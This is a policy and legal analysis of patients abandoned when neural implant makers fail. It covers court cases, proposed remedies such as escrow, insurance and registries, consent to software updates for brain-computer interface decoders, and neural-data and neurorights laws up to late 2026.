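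*Consent in flux* recounts that Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues studied the views of 23 researchers and 21 trial participants and found no clear standard on whether people should keep an experimental implant or have it removed when a trial ends. A researcher can also take a job elsewhere and leave participants at a hospital that no longer has the money or expertise to continue.

Seeger's case is hard to fit into the 2024 definition. She meets the general definition exactly, because she couldn't keep her device working by her own means, but it is difficult to say who abandoned her. The insurer had never promised to cover an experimental device, the trial may have kept to its plan, and the hospital stepped in. She went without treatment for four months, while each organisation could point to a limit on its own responsibility.

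### What the cases can't show

These cases show that manufacturers have abandoned patients in several countries and with several kinds of device, even when the treatment was working. But people collected the cases because something had gone wrong, so a patient considering surgery can't use them to estimate how likely abandonment is. Kouvas and colleagues write that nobody has done a systematic analysis of past failures, and in November 2025 Kouvas was still planning one.

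Calculating how often manufacturer withdrawals affect patients would require a reliable count of everyone with a neural implant, which doesn't exist. Saver and Saver say that the total has not been well estimated and recommend a registry. Surgeons have placed more than one million cochlear implants. Martinez-Nunez, Rozell and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that 300,000 deep brain stimulation devices have been implanted worldwide, though their abstract gives the same number for leads, and many patients have two leads.

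It is tempting to combine the figures anyway. Argus II, Autonomic Technologies, NeuroVista, NeuroControl, Retina Implant and Nuvectra together account for about 4,350 people, which is

4,350 / 1,300,000 ≈ 0.3%

of the cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation devices. But the result is meaningless, because none of those 4,350 people had either kind of device. For retinal implants the record is much worse. Second Sight and Retina Implant both stopped in 2019, and Pixium went into liquidation less than five years later. The risk seems to be concentrated in young companies with one new product, and an average across all implants would hide this.

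The numbers also include people who would have stopped using their implants anyway. At the highest published removal rate for spinal cord stimulators, 38%, 1,140 of Nuvectra's 3,000 patients would have had theirs removed even if the company had prospered. Other losses are left out. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a battery is unlikely to be counted in a tally based on failed companies.

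Fierce Biotech, Science Friday and MedTech Dive all draw on the *IEEE Spectrum* investigation of the Argus II, so their accounts don't independently confirm it. The manufacturer's own statements do confirm the main facts, including the layoffs and the limited stock of parts. The evidence on Autonomic Technologies is thinner because the published accounts don't clearly date its closure or the later return of access.

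Medical follow-up has similar gaps. Xing and colleagues found that studies of implanted BCIs are small and sometimes share participants, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. They list loss of support among the events that can lead to further surgery, removal or an inactive implant left in place. Without longer follow-up, nobody knows how often each of these outcomes occurs or how patients fare afterwards.

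### What changes when the implant needs a learned model

Most of the devices in these cases used little or no machine learning. NeuroVista's comes closest to an AI-enabled implant, because it had to recognise the patterns in each person's brain activity that preceded a seizure. The cases are therefore good evidence about money, parts and proprietary software, but weaker evidence about what happens to someone whose decoder needs regular refitting.

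The main difference is likely to be timing. Suppose the maker of a retinal implant closes and 10% of the remaining external processors break each year, with no replacements. After five years

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59% of users would still have a working processor. The losses would come one person at a time, and users could share spare parts, as some Argus II users did. A BCI user has to worry about broken parts too, but her signals would also drift while everything still worked. If only the maker's staff could recalibrate her decoder, she might lose good control within weeks or months. And if the decoder ran on the maker's server, every user would lose it on the day the server closed.

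When Autonomic Technologies collapsed, its stimulators still worked, but users could no longer adjust them, and the treatment became less effective over time. This is the nearest comparison to the situation of someone with an abandoned decoder. Her problem would be more severe because she would need adjustments far more often.

A system that recalibrates itself, as Casey Harrell's speech BCI does, would postpone the problem. His probably wouldn't fail as soon as his research team left, but he would lose the team's improvements and repairs, so any remaining bugs and security flaws would go unfixed. Nobody has published a study of how long a modern speech decoder stays useful without its developers. A planned test, with the participant's agreement and the team ready to step back in, would be more informative than collecting more examples of company failures.

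An implant with a learned decoder would also take more resources to support after its manufacturer withdrew. The institutions that helped NeuroControl's users had to maintain hardware and adjust stimulation. With a learned decoder, they would also need the user's recordings, the training software and people who could work out why a model had got worse. A buyer in a liquidation might take only the assets it found valuable, keeping the pooled recordings to train its next product and leaving current users with a model nobody maintained.

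Removing the implant could be harder as well. Kouvas and colleagues cite Neuralink's leadership as saying that its electrode threads may be removable in the first three months, before scar tissue forms. A user whose decoder failed might therefore have to choose between having a risky operation and keeping an implant that did nothing.

The BrainGate BCI programme survived the failure of Cyberkinetics, the company that had commercialised its system. Brown University, Massachusetts General Hospital and other non-profit institutions continued the work as BrainGate2. They were better placed to do this than most organisations because their research needed people who could fit decoders anyway. However, universities fund much of that expertise with grants, which can end suddenly, as the cancellations of 2025 showed.

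## Who must keep an implant working after its maker stops

US law rarely requires anyone to keep an implant working after its maker stops supporting it. Saver and Saver examined the claims an abandoned patient might bring and concluded that most would probably fail. A moral duty is easier to defend, but a company that has closed can't carry it out, so someone has to arrange the money, software and staff while the company is still in business.

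### What a patient can claim in court

Patients have no general right to an experimental treatment. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two drug cases. In 1979 the US Supreme Court refused to let terminally ill cancer patients have Laetrile, an unapproved and now discredited drug. In 2007 a federal appeals court found no constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of testing.

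An abandoned patient needs a claim against a particular person or company, and the obvious one is negligence. Courts usually judge a doctor's care by what other doctors do. Since patients have commonly received little support after a clinical trial, a doctor who offers little may still meet that standard. Doctors also have a duty not to abandon patients, but they can generally end the relationship if they give the patient notice and time to find another doctor. In some states, a patient can sue for abandonment only if she was at a critical stage or needed immediate attention.

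She would also have to prove harm. Malpractice claims rarely succeed without physical injury, and a trial's sponsor can reply that nobody had proved the device worked. Fleeting and colleagues use the term "deprivation harms" for the return of a severe illness, or the loss of a restored ability, when an implant stops working. They suggest that the people who ran the trial could be liable for negligence, but only if those people had a duty to maintain the implant.

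A warning in the consent form weakens her case further, even if she has forgotten it. In one study that Saver and Saver cite, about a third of neural implant participants couldn't recall any discussion of post-trial access only days or weeks after that discussion.

### The Amgen cases

A patient seems to have a better claim if someone promised her continued treatment. The best-known test of such a promise involved a drug delivered through an implant. The American company Amgen was testing GDNF, a protein intended to protect the brain cells that die in Parkinson's disease. Surgeons placed a pump in each participant's abdomen and ran catheters from it into the brain. The consent form said participants could choose to continue treatment for 24 months after the study, but also that the funder might stop the study early "for a variety of reasons" (*Abney v. Amgen*, Sixth Circuit, 2006).

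The trial had 34 participants. Motor scores improved by 10% with GDNF and 4.5% with a placebo, far short of the 25% advantage Amgen had hoped for. Amgen then gave everyone the drug, but stopped in September 2004 after some participants developed antibodies to it and monkeys in a separate study developed brain lesions. Some participants were convinced GDNF was helping them, and the trial's doctors in Kentucky swore it was safe and effective. The FDA was willing to let them keep taking it, but Amgen refused, on the advice of seven of its eight outside experts. Amgen (2005) said further treatment could cause permanent harm, while the participants suspected its real reason was financial.

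Eight participants in Kentucky and two in New York asked judges to order Amgen to resume supplying its drug. In *Suthers v. Amgen, Inc*, Castel (2005) called the New York plaintiffs "courageous individuals" but ruled against them. The Los Angeles Times' *Amgen Wins Drug Suit Ruling* reports that the Kentucky judge's father had Parkinson's disease. That judge also refused, because he didn't think forcing a company to supply a drug it considered potentially harmful would serve the public.

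The Kentucky participants appealed to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost on all three of their arguments:

- They claimed breach of contract, but Amgen had never signed the consent form. It had a separate agreement with the university, which said that the university couldn't make commitments on Amgen's behalf.
- They relied on promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise binding without a contract if someone reasonably acted on it. The judges found that any promise had come from the trial's doctors, who were not Amgen's agents.
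- They claimed that Amgen had a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put their interests first. The judges found no sign that Amgen had agreed to act mainly for their benefit.

These decisions did not finally settle the participants' claims. The participants wanted the drug immediately, so the judges only had to decide whether they were likely to win in the end. Two of the three appeal judges added that the consent form might bind the university, but the third declined to join that remark. Even if a university lost such a case, it might be unable to supply a drug, or an implant's software, that belongs to someone else.

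Participants in BCI trials might do better, because the judges relied heavily on the distance between Amgen and the participants. Some BCI companies deal with their users directly, as Neuralink's own medical team did when it discussed with Noland Arbaugh what to do about his loose threads. If such a company promised a participant in writing that it would maintain her implant, she wouldn't have to show that somebody else had made the promise on its behalf. A company that stopped for lack of money also couldn't use Amgen's defense that it had stopped for safety reasons.

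People with an approved implant have no trial agreement to rely on. Argus II users could cite a Second Sight executive's promise of support, but the promise was made to a newspaper, which is a weak basis for a contract. Even a patient who wins a claim against a bankrupt company usually just becomes another creditor waiting to be paid.

### What research rules and ethics codes require

Federal research rules barely cover what happens after a trial. Researchers must tell participants how long the study is expected to last and when they might have to leave it. The rules don't expressly require researchers to mention that a company may stop for business reasons, or to provide support afterwards. An ethics board can insist on a support plan, but it can't withdraw its approval once the study has finished. At most, it can threaten to reject the team's next study. Saver and Saver also find nothing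 that clearly requires the FDA to consider the risk of lost support when it approves a device.

The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethics code for medical research, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving a treatment they still need if the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. It doesn't specify how beneficial the treatment must be, how long the support should last or which party should pay.

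In an international survey of people running neural implant trials, 88% said they had included a post-trial plan in their application to an ethics board, and 77% said they had put one in the consent form. Yet Foulkes and colleagues, who cite this survey, write that participants "almost always" lose access to maintenance and care when a trial ends. Both can be true because a plan may specify only that the participant or her insurer will have to pay.

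Funders have more power than ethics boards because they can refuse money before anyone has surgery. Some NIH grants now require a long-term care plan. An NIH working group recommended offering participants a place in a follow-up study that pays for their support, and having Medicare cover the device from the end of the trial until FDA approval.

### The moral argument for continued support

The argument that a maker owes its patients more than the law demands can be set out in five premises:

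1. The implant makes the patient dependent on it.
2. Removing it, or leaving it in place without support, puts her at risk.
3. The maker profits from her or learns from her.
4. Only the maker can maintain the device.
5. A company that knowingly makes someone dependent for its own benefit, and is the only one that can prevent the resulting harm, should prevent it if the cost is reasonable.

If all five are true, the maker should keep supporting the implant or arrange for someone else to do so.

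Patients' dependence on implants is well documented. Foulkes and colleagues cite studies in which symptoms returned after deep brain stimulation stopped, sometimes worse than before treatment. One participant in a depression trial said, "If this turns off, I get sick again." Even if a maker argues that the disease makes her ill, losing the implant would not simply put her back where she started. She has had brain surgery, and the hardware in her head can make MRI scans difficult and exclude her from trials of other treatments.

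Removing an implant is also risky, but that risk supports a narrower duty, which a maker could meet by paying for surgery or for checks on a deactivated implant. Most trial participants end up with a deactivated implant, according to Foulkes and colleagues. That may be safe, but the person still loses any speech or relief from depression that the implant provided.

The claim about profit is often false. Second Sight, for example, spent far more on visual prostheses than it earned from the Argus II, although it did learn from its users and went on to develop Orion. Saver and Saver accept that researchers owe participants something in return, but argue that help in moving to a standard treatment could be enough. This is fair when a standard treatment works for the patient, but many people join these trials because none did.

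A maker partly determines whether anyone else can maintain its implants. NeuroControl's users kept their hand-grasp stimulators because two institutions knew how to maintain them. Autonomic Technologies' users lost the software that adjusted their implants, although it already existed. A maker that can't afford to continue can still do a lot for its patients by giving someone else the means to take over.

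The best objection to the fifth premise is that participants consented. If a participant knew that support would end with the trial and still chose to take part, demanding more on her behalf may be paternalistic. Some participants in an interview study agreed that people who had been warned should bear part of the cost. This is a good reply to a demand for free lifelong care, but it gives little reason to refuse someone who only wants a copy of software that the company no longer uses.

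Makers also shouldn't have to support a device that doesn't work. Saver and Saver suggest that sponsors specify before a trial what would count as too dangerous or too ineffective, and that independent experts review any decision to stop on those grounds. The experts should look at individual results as well as the average.

The argument therefore supports a limited duty. Makers should pay for a safe exit and let others take over. They should also pay to keep the implant working for a stated number of years if the patient clearly benefits and has no comparable alternative.

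### Are brain implants a special case?

Foulkes and colleagues argue that disputes over post-trial access to brain implants are in a class of their own. They give six reasons. Participants have severe illnesses that other treatments haven't helped. The implant is invasive and hard to remove, and it needs support that few places offer. It can become part of a person's identity. Participants often don't understand the risk of losing support, and they have few alternatives if they lose it. Foulkes and colleagues therefore suggest that judges might decide claims about brain implants differently from the Amgen cases.

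Saver and Saver answer that other treatments have similar effects. A heart implant can let someone walk and feed herself again, and a person can come to see an artificial limb or a reconstructed breast as part of her body. Cancer patients also join trials as a last hope, and hip replacement patients also forget what they consented to. Strict rules for neural implants alone could lead companies to develop something else, which would hurt future patients with the same illnesses.

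Saver and Saver's main example is the Amgen trial, whose participants depended on a drug as deeply as many people depend on an implant. One said the drug "gave me back my life". But these participants had pumps in their abdomens and catheters in their brains, so they were much more like people with brain stimulators than people taking a pill. Saver and Saver also concede that most hospitals with a cardiology department can support a pacemaker, while neural implants often need specialists.

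Most of the six reasons are not specific to the brain. A rule could apply to any implant that is risky to remove, needs support only its maker can give, and has no good substitute. It would cover many BCIs and some devices elsewhere in the body, but not implants that any competent hospital can maintain. Saver and Saver want their proposals to apply to every technology with a risk of abandonment, so such a rule should be acceptable to them.

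Calling the implants special would also do little to solve the problem that defeated the Amgen participants, which is that a contract doesn't bind a company that didn't sign it. At most, a judge might be more willing to find that a sponsor owed a duty of care to someone with a brain implant. Neither article measures how much a support requirement would cost or how many projects it would deter.

### Money set aside in advance

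Researchers have proposed six main ways to protect patients. They differ in who pays and in what must happen before patients get help.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | The maker, and so its investors and customers | The end of support, or insolvency, depending on the contract |
| Insurance | The maker, through premiums | An event named in the policy |
| Escrow of code and models | The maker pays for deposits; whoever takes over pays to use them | Insolvency or failure to provide support |
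| Public or non-profit guarantor | Taxpayers, or all makers through a levy | No company is willing to support the implant |
| Priority for patients in insolvency | The maker's creditors, who get less back | Formal insolvency proceedings |
| Registry | Makers or the government | Every implantation |

Saver and Saver want ethics boards to make sponsors post a bond, buy insurance or put money in a separate account before a trial begins, unless the board gives written reasons for an exception. The money would then be available even if the sponsor went bankrupt, and nobody would have to argue later about who should pay.

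A rough calculation shows how much money this could take. Suppose a maker closes with 350 users, about as many as the Argus II had. All the other figures are invented. A small support team costs $600,000 a year, parts and repairs cost $2,000 per user a year, support lasts 10 years, and the fund earns 3% a year after inflation. The yearly cost is

600,000 + 350 × 2,000 = $1,300,000

and the fund needs

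1,300,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) / 0.03 ≈ $11.1 million

on the day the maker closes. That is about $31,700 per user, or roughly a fifth of what Medicare paid for an Argus II. But it is also more than a third of everything the product earned, so Saver and Saver's concern about deterrence is reasonable. Twenty years of support would take about $19.3 million.

The support team costs the same however many users there are, so with 50 users the fund would need about $119,000 for each. Small companies with a first product would therefore find separate funds hardest to afford, and they are also the most likely to fail.

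A fund like this could have paid a few experts and bought replacement processors for Argus II users, if it had become available when support shrank and not only at bankruptcy. A rule for ethics boards wouldn't have covered most of these users, because they received the implant as an approved product outside a trial. The FDA, or whoever paid for the implants, would have had to require the fund. Autonomic Technologies' users could have used the money to buy spare parts or other treatment, but it wouldn't have given them the right to use the company's software.

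### Insurance

Insurance spreads the cost over many makers, most of which won't fail in a given year. If the maker in the example had a 30% chance of closing (also an invented figure), the expected cost would be about $3.3 million, or $9,500 per user, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The maker would have to pay the premium at each operation, because a company in trouble might stop paying just before its patients needed the coverage.

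An insurer would struggle to set the real premium. Nobody knows how often implant makers fail, and there are too few of them to estimate the rate reliably from past failures. Several could also fail at once if investors lost interest in the field.

An insurance policy that covered only a maker's insolvency would have paid Argus II users nothing, because Second Sight cut its support without going bankrupt and later merged with another company. Autonomic Technologies collapsed, so its users would have had a better claim, though a payout alone couldn't have restored access to the software.

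Health insurers could also pay, but they often refuse to cover experimental devices. When NeuroPace ran into financial trouble while developing its epilepsy stimulator, neither insurers nor academic hospitals would pay for participants' care after the study. NeuroPace donated devices, doctors treated uninsured participants for free, and the hospitals promised only to look for cheaper or free care. This arrangement worked because NeuroPace survived and the doctors were generous.

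### What code escrow would need

Kouvas and colleagues propose that companies deposit technical documents and detailed "masterplans" of their software and AI systems in secure repositories, so that others could keep the devices working if a company disappeared. However, source code on its own is of little use.

Suppose a BCI maker closes while 40 people speak through its implants, and an escrow agent releases the source code to a university hospital. The hospital's engineers first need the original build tools and licences for other companies' components to turn the code into working software. If the deposited code is two years old or missing a file, the program they build may differ from the one the patients use. To prevent this, an independent engineer could build the software from every new deposit and check that it matches the version the maker released.

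The implants would then reject the hospital's firmware, because the hospital can't sign it. The maker could deposit its signing key too, but anyone who stole the key could sign harmful software for all 40 patients. A safer method is to divide the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three of them, but no fewer, can sign an update. The maker has to set this up while it still controls the key.

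Meanwhile, the patients' signals keep drifting. To refit the decoders, the engineers need the current models, the training software and recordings from each patient. The maker may also have trained a shared model on recordings from other people, who never agreed to share them with the hospital. Depositing the finished model without those recordings would avoid most of the consent problem. The hospital could then adapt the model to each patient, but building a better one would be harder.

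The hospital also needs legal permission. If the BCI is still experimental, someone must take over as the trial's sponsor. If it is approved, the maker owns the approval, which its creditors may be trying to sell, and significant software changes would still need FDA review. Saver and Saver point out that companies usually prefer to keep their intellectual property free of commitments so they can sell it or use it to repay debts. The escrow contract should give the hospital a licence from the start, since creditors may find it easier to challenge one that begins only at bankruptcy.

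Finally, the hospital has to accept liability. If a decoder it had repaired made a patient appear to agree to an operation she had refused, she could sue the hospital, even if the fault was in the maker's original code. Many hospitals would refuse that risk. A support fund could pay for their insurance, or a law could protect people who take over an abandoned device and act carefully. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would leave patients with no remedy for careless work.

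After Nuvectra collapsed, the buyer of its intellectual property made the proprietary information available to other companies. This was the nearest thing to a real test of sharing such information, but Kouvas and colleagues name no company that used it to help Nuvectra's patients.

The program that adjusted Autonomic Technologies' stimulators already existed, so users did not need source code, a signing key or new firmware. If an escrow agent had held working copies of the program, the equipment to run it, the passwords and a licence for clinics, doctors could probably have kept adjusting the stimulators within the approved settings, although spare parts would still have run short.

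Code escrow would have been little help to Argus II users, because their software kept working. When one man's processor shattered, he needed a replacement, so drawings, test equipment and a stock of components would have been more useful to him than the code.

### A guarantor of last resort

A deposit does not come with people who know how to use it, but a public or non-profit guarantor could provide them. Kouvas and colleagues suggest that such bodies step in when a company fails. They also suggest contracts that would require established companies to assign a small part of their staff to failed companies' devices. The established companies have good engineers, but someone who designs cochlear implants may know little about a stimulator for headaches. The failed company's owners may also not want a rival to see its designs.

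A guarantor would probably have helped Argus II users more than any other proposal. With a few technicians and the remaining stock, it could have repaired processors for years, much as two institutions did for NeuroControl's users. But the Argus II was sold in Europe and the United States, so governments would have had to agree on who would pay for which users. To help Autonomic Technologies' users, a guarantor would have needed a legal right to the software. It could then also have trained doctors and supplied parts.

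Makers might spend less on support if they knew someone else would take over. A levy on every implant sold would make the industry pay for its own failures, and the guarantor could charge more to companies that hadn't deposited what it would need to support their implants. The guarantor would also have to decide which devices deserved support, since money spent on an ineffective stimulator wouldn't be available for a useful one.

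The public seems to favour sharing the cost. Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results from a nationally representative survey in which 77% of respondents disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining an experimental device that helps them. The result does not settle whether companies, insurers or taxpayers should pay instead.

### Putting patients ahead of creditors

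Kouvas and colleagues also want the law to recognise patients as stakeholders, particularly when a manufacturer becomes insolvent. This could mean paying patients' claims before those of other creditors, or attaching conditions to the sale of the company's assets.

Requiring a buyer to let clinics use the maker's software could protect patients when priority over ordinary creditors would not. Suppose a bankrupt maker owes its bank $5 million, secured on its patents and software, and a buyer offers $2 million for them. If patients are paid after the bank but before ordinary creditors, they get nothing, because the bank takes the full $2 million. If the court instead requires the buyer to let clinics use the existing software, patients keep their treatment. The buyer may offer a little less, and the bank would bear that loss. Banks would then probably charge implant makers more for loans.

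A condition like this could have greatly helped Autonomic Technologies' users, because another company bought the intellectual property. If a court had supervised the sale, it could have made access to the software one of the terms. The condition wouldn't have helped Argus II users when Second Sight cut its support in 2020, because the company wasn't in insolvency proceedings. A case like theirs is better suited to Saver and Saver's idea of "legacy programs", in which a sponsor plans before the trial for support to continue after a takeover or sale.

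### A registry of implants

A registry would make the other proposals work better, though it wouldn't repair any implants itself. An insurer needs to know how often support ends, and a guarantor needs to know how many people have a device and where they live. Saver and Saver propose a mandatory, publicly searchable registry of each neural implant's recalls and reports of harm. To help abandoned patients, it would also need a confidential section with their contact details, the version of their implant and the clinic that looks after it.

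The registry would have to last for decades. Saver and Saver cite an analysis of recalled neural implants, which found that recalls began an average of fifteen years after a device's first FDA approval. A registry run by the maker could disappear with the maker, so a public body or a medical society should run it.

Argus II users said they learned second-hand that their support was shrinking. With a registry, someone could have told all of them at once and matched people who had spare processors with people who needed them. A registry of Autonomic Technologies' users would have given the new owner of the software a list of people to contact. It could also have recorded how many of them ever got a working stimulator back.

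## Consent to updates and the neurorights proposals

A patient signs a consent form before her operation, but the maker may keep changing the implant's software for decades, and the form covers only some of those changes. Ethicists and neuroscientists have proposed new human rights, called neurorights, to protect people's brains and minds from misuse of technology, and some governments have written versions of them into law. Most of these laws protect recordings of brain activity, and few deal with changes to the device.

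### What consent to surgery covers

Before implanting an approved device, US clinicians must generally explain its foreseeable, material risks and the reasonable alternatives. Saver and Saver add that participants in a clinical trial must also be told that the device is experimental and what the study is for.

Consent to a deep brain stimulator clearly covers later changes to the current within the approved range, because adjustment is part of the treatment. It probably covers repairs too, since few patients would want an implant whose faults nobody could fix.

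New functions are harder to justify by the patient's original consent. Suppose a woman agrees in 2026 to a brain-computer interface that moves a cursor, and her consent form mentions "software updates". In 2031 the maker adds a program that estimates her mood from the same signals. The hardware hasn't changed, but when she signed the form she had no chance to consider whether she wanted anyone to monitor her mood. A fair test is whether a reasonable patient would have wanted to know about the change before surgery, and whether the form described it well enough for her to weigh it.

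A new decoder that helps most users and harms a few is a borderline case under this test. A harmed user could have learned from the consent form that updates sometimes make control worse, but not that her own control would get worse.

The legal duty is also poorly suited to updates because it falls mainly on the people who provide treatment. A maker that sends new software through a phone app years later may have no contact with the patient except through its licence terms.

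### What participants remember and want

Even a well-written consent form may be little help years later. In one study, about a third of participants couldn't recall discussing post-trial access soon after the conversation, and Saver and Saver report that the proportion was about the same six months later. They also describe interviews with people from five brain stimulator trials, some of whom misunderstood the planned move to ordinary care. The interviewers suspected that hope of relief had distracted them from what would happen later.

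When an update arrives in year six, a patient can't use information she has forgotten, though forgetting it doesn't make her consent invalid. What patients remember about post-trial access is only indirect evidence of what they would remember about update terms. Saver and Saver argue that patients need several focused conversations instead of a single form, but current consent law gives doctors little incentive to hold them.

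For *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, Parsons, Skolnik and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 US patients and research participants for about an hour each. Fifteen thought they had generally received enough information, but 11 named something they wished they had known, such as how likely the device was to fail. Nine stressed the need to discuss long-term care early, including batteries and software updates. One man with an experimental implant wondered who would understand it if his doctor retired or he moved to another city.

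Thirteen of the 16 interviewees thought companies should maintain the devices, and 15 thought participants should be able to keep using a device that helped them without undue risk. These views are useful but limited evidence about updates, because half of the interviewees had used only non-invasive technology, such as magnetic stimulation or brain scans, and the reported findings don't cover whether they would accept automatic changes. Nine emphasised early discussions, but the other seven may have wanted them too.

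Some patients may remember little because they received little information. Parsons and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Starke and others, which found that consent documents often lacked detail about long-term access, maintenance and the possible end of support.

### One-time, tiered and per-update consent

With one-time consent, the patient's signature before surgery authorises all later updates. This lets the maker repair faults quickly, but gives the patient least control over changes nobody foresaw.

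With per-update consent, the maker asks before each change. The patient can then decide with current information, but the number of requests may become unmanageable. Asking Casey Harrell about each of the 29 changes in his research team's timeline would have been reasonable, but one automatic refit a day would have added about 500 requests over the same 17 months. Most people would soon agree without reading them. The maker also has to ask while the old decoder still works, because some users can't answer without it.

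Tiered consent lets the patient decide in advance how to handle each kind of change. A state bill summarised by BillTrack50, with wording close to a Vermont proposal, would require separate consent for each category of BCI action. The user could withdraw consent for the collection or sharing of her neural data at any time, and the holder would then have to destroy the data immediately. This could deprive her decoder of recordings it needs for its next refit. She should be able to stop the maker from sharing her data while keeping a copy for her own device.

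A tiered scheme for updates could work as follows:

| Kind of change | Example | When the maker asks | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refit within tested limits | Daily recalibration | Before surgery, with yearly reminders | Pause refits and see a record of them |
| Security repair that shouldn't alter function | A patch to the radio software | Before surgery, with notice of each patch | Postpone it, or refuse after hearing the risks |
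| Change the user may notice | A new decoder or a redesigned app | Each time | Try it and return to the old version for a stated period |
| New purpose | Mood detection or sharing recordings | Each time, after a conversation | Refuse without losing existing functions |

The maker shouldn't decide alone which category an update belongs in, because it could label a new decoder as routine to avoid asking for consent. An ethics board could check the categories during a trial, and a regulator could check them once the device is on sale.

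Users also need to know how long they can keep an old version. Mathews and Kim (2026) recommend in *When Thoughts Go Digital* that makers tell users how long each update will be supported. A patient who refuses a new decoder can then plan for the date when support for the old one ends.

### When a BCI feels like part of oneself

*Consent in flux* argues that consent given before surgery can lose some of its authority once a person has lived with a BCI. Its argument concerns forms that say the device will come out at the end of a study, and runs roughly like this:

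1. Before the operation, nobody can know what living with the BCI will be like for her.
2. After long use, she may depend on it and experience it as part of herself.
3. Removing it would then take away more than the equipment she originally agreed to give up.
4. The present wishes of a person able to make her own decisions normally deserve more weight than her earlier instructions.

The original consent form therefore can't settle whether surgeons should remove the BCI, though it may still have been valid for the operation and the research.

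Interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine BCI users support the second premise. One user, called Nicole, stopped saying that she had moved the robotic arm and began saying "I moved my arm." Rita Leggett's account of losing part of herself when surgeons removed her implant also supports it.

A participant might try to bind herself in advance to a decision, knowing that she could later change her mind. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. *Consent in flux* objects that doctors generally don't enforce an advance directive against a competent patient who now disagrees with it. This objection is strong because her later decision rests on experience she couldn't have had before.

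The tasks a user has come to need her BCI for are a better guide to how much its removal would harm her than her feeling of ownership is. Nicole said hers began on about the second day of training, long before most people would have reorganised their lives around a device.

*Consent in flux* proposes new consent conversations when the user gains reliable control of the device, when it begins to affect her daily life significantly, when the trial nears its end, and whenever she says she wants to keep the device or have it removed. Clinicians could also use these conversations to review her choices about updates.

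The argument also applies to some updates. If a woman acts and speaks through a decoder, replacing it may take away abilities she has built up, even though the electrodes stay in place. A general clause about updates should therefore count for less as consent when the maker wants to replace her decoder than when it wants to repair the radio software. A new decoder can still be better than the old one. Harrell welcomed his new speech decoder, and another user might also agree to a replacement if asked.

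### The original neurorights proposals

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights:

- Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use technology that alters one's mental states, or to refuse it. Ienca and Andorno concentrate on refusal.
- Mental privacy protects the information that devices record from a person's brain against unauthorised access and spread.
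- Mental integrity protects against an act that meets three conditions: it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, the person hasn't consented, and it causes physical or psychological harm.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity, including her habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, from changes that others make to her brain function without consent. A violation need not cause harm.

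The same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*. The priorities were privacy and consent; agency (the ability to choose one's own actions) and identity; augmentation (enhancing people's abilities); and bias. They wanted neural data to stay unshared unless the person it came from chose to share it, and they wanted international treaties to protect agency and identity. They also criticised consent forms for focusing on the physical risks of surgery and neglecting effects on mood, personality and the sense of self.

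Yuste and the Neurorights Foundation, which he co-founded, later made "free will" a separate neuroright. The foundation defines it as ultimate control over one's own decisions, without unknown manipulation by external neurotechnology.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require scientific and technological development to respect people's lives and their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

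Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then invoked it in a case against Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain activity through the scalp. The free version of Emotiv's software didn't let him export his recordings, which the company kept for its own use. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The court held that using such data for research needed specific consent. The case was about stored recordings, so it gives little guidance on whether someone can refuse a software update.

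Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data in April 2024. California followed that September, and Connecticut and Montana followed in 2025. As Mathews and Kim explain, Colorado requires clear notice, affirmative consent, security measures and an assessment of the risks of processing the data. Montana requires companies to get express consent for activities such as collection, marketing and research use. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) called Montana's framework the most extensive at the time.

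In June 2026 Vermont became the fifth state to class neural data as sensitive, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The Vermont law, S.71, takes effect on 1 January 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*). Delaware's legislature also passed a neural rights bill, which was awaiting the governor's decision, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

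On 30 September 2026, California added a law restricting workplace AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law could benefit an employee with a BCI, but it doesn't give her any say over the BCI's software.

The state privacy laws have the same limit. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, told KFF Health News that the Colorado, California and Montana laws aim to protect neural data itself, not to regulate the algorithms that use it. A user might therefore be able to stop a manufacturer from selling her neural recordings but still be unable to keep her old decoder after an update.

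Vermont went further with a second law, Act 101, which the governor approved on 18 May 2026, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026). The text that both chambers passed, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), recognises rights to neural data privacy, to freedom of thought, to change one's decision about neurotechnology, and to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. These rights could apply to an implant's software, but the list doesn't specify who must respect each one or what a patient can do about a violation. In February 2026, when the bill was still a proposal, Cooley (2026) counted it among those that would let individuals sue.

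No comprehensive federal privacy law fills the gaps. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data but can't directly regulate medical devices, which is the FDA's job. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, generally covers providers, insurers and some of their business partners. Saver and Saver point out that HIPAA may not cover data an implant generates for its manufacturer.

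The MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, remains a proposal. It would direct the FTC to study how the United States should protect neural data. Any new duties for implant makers would have to come later.

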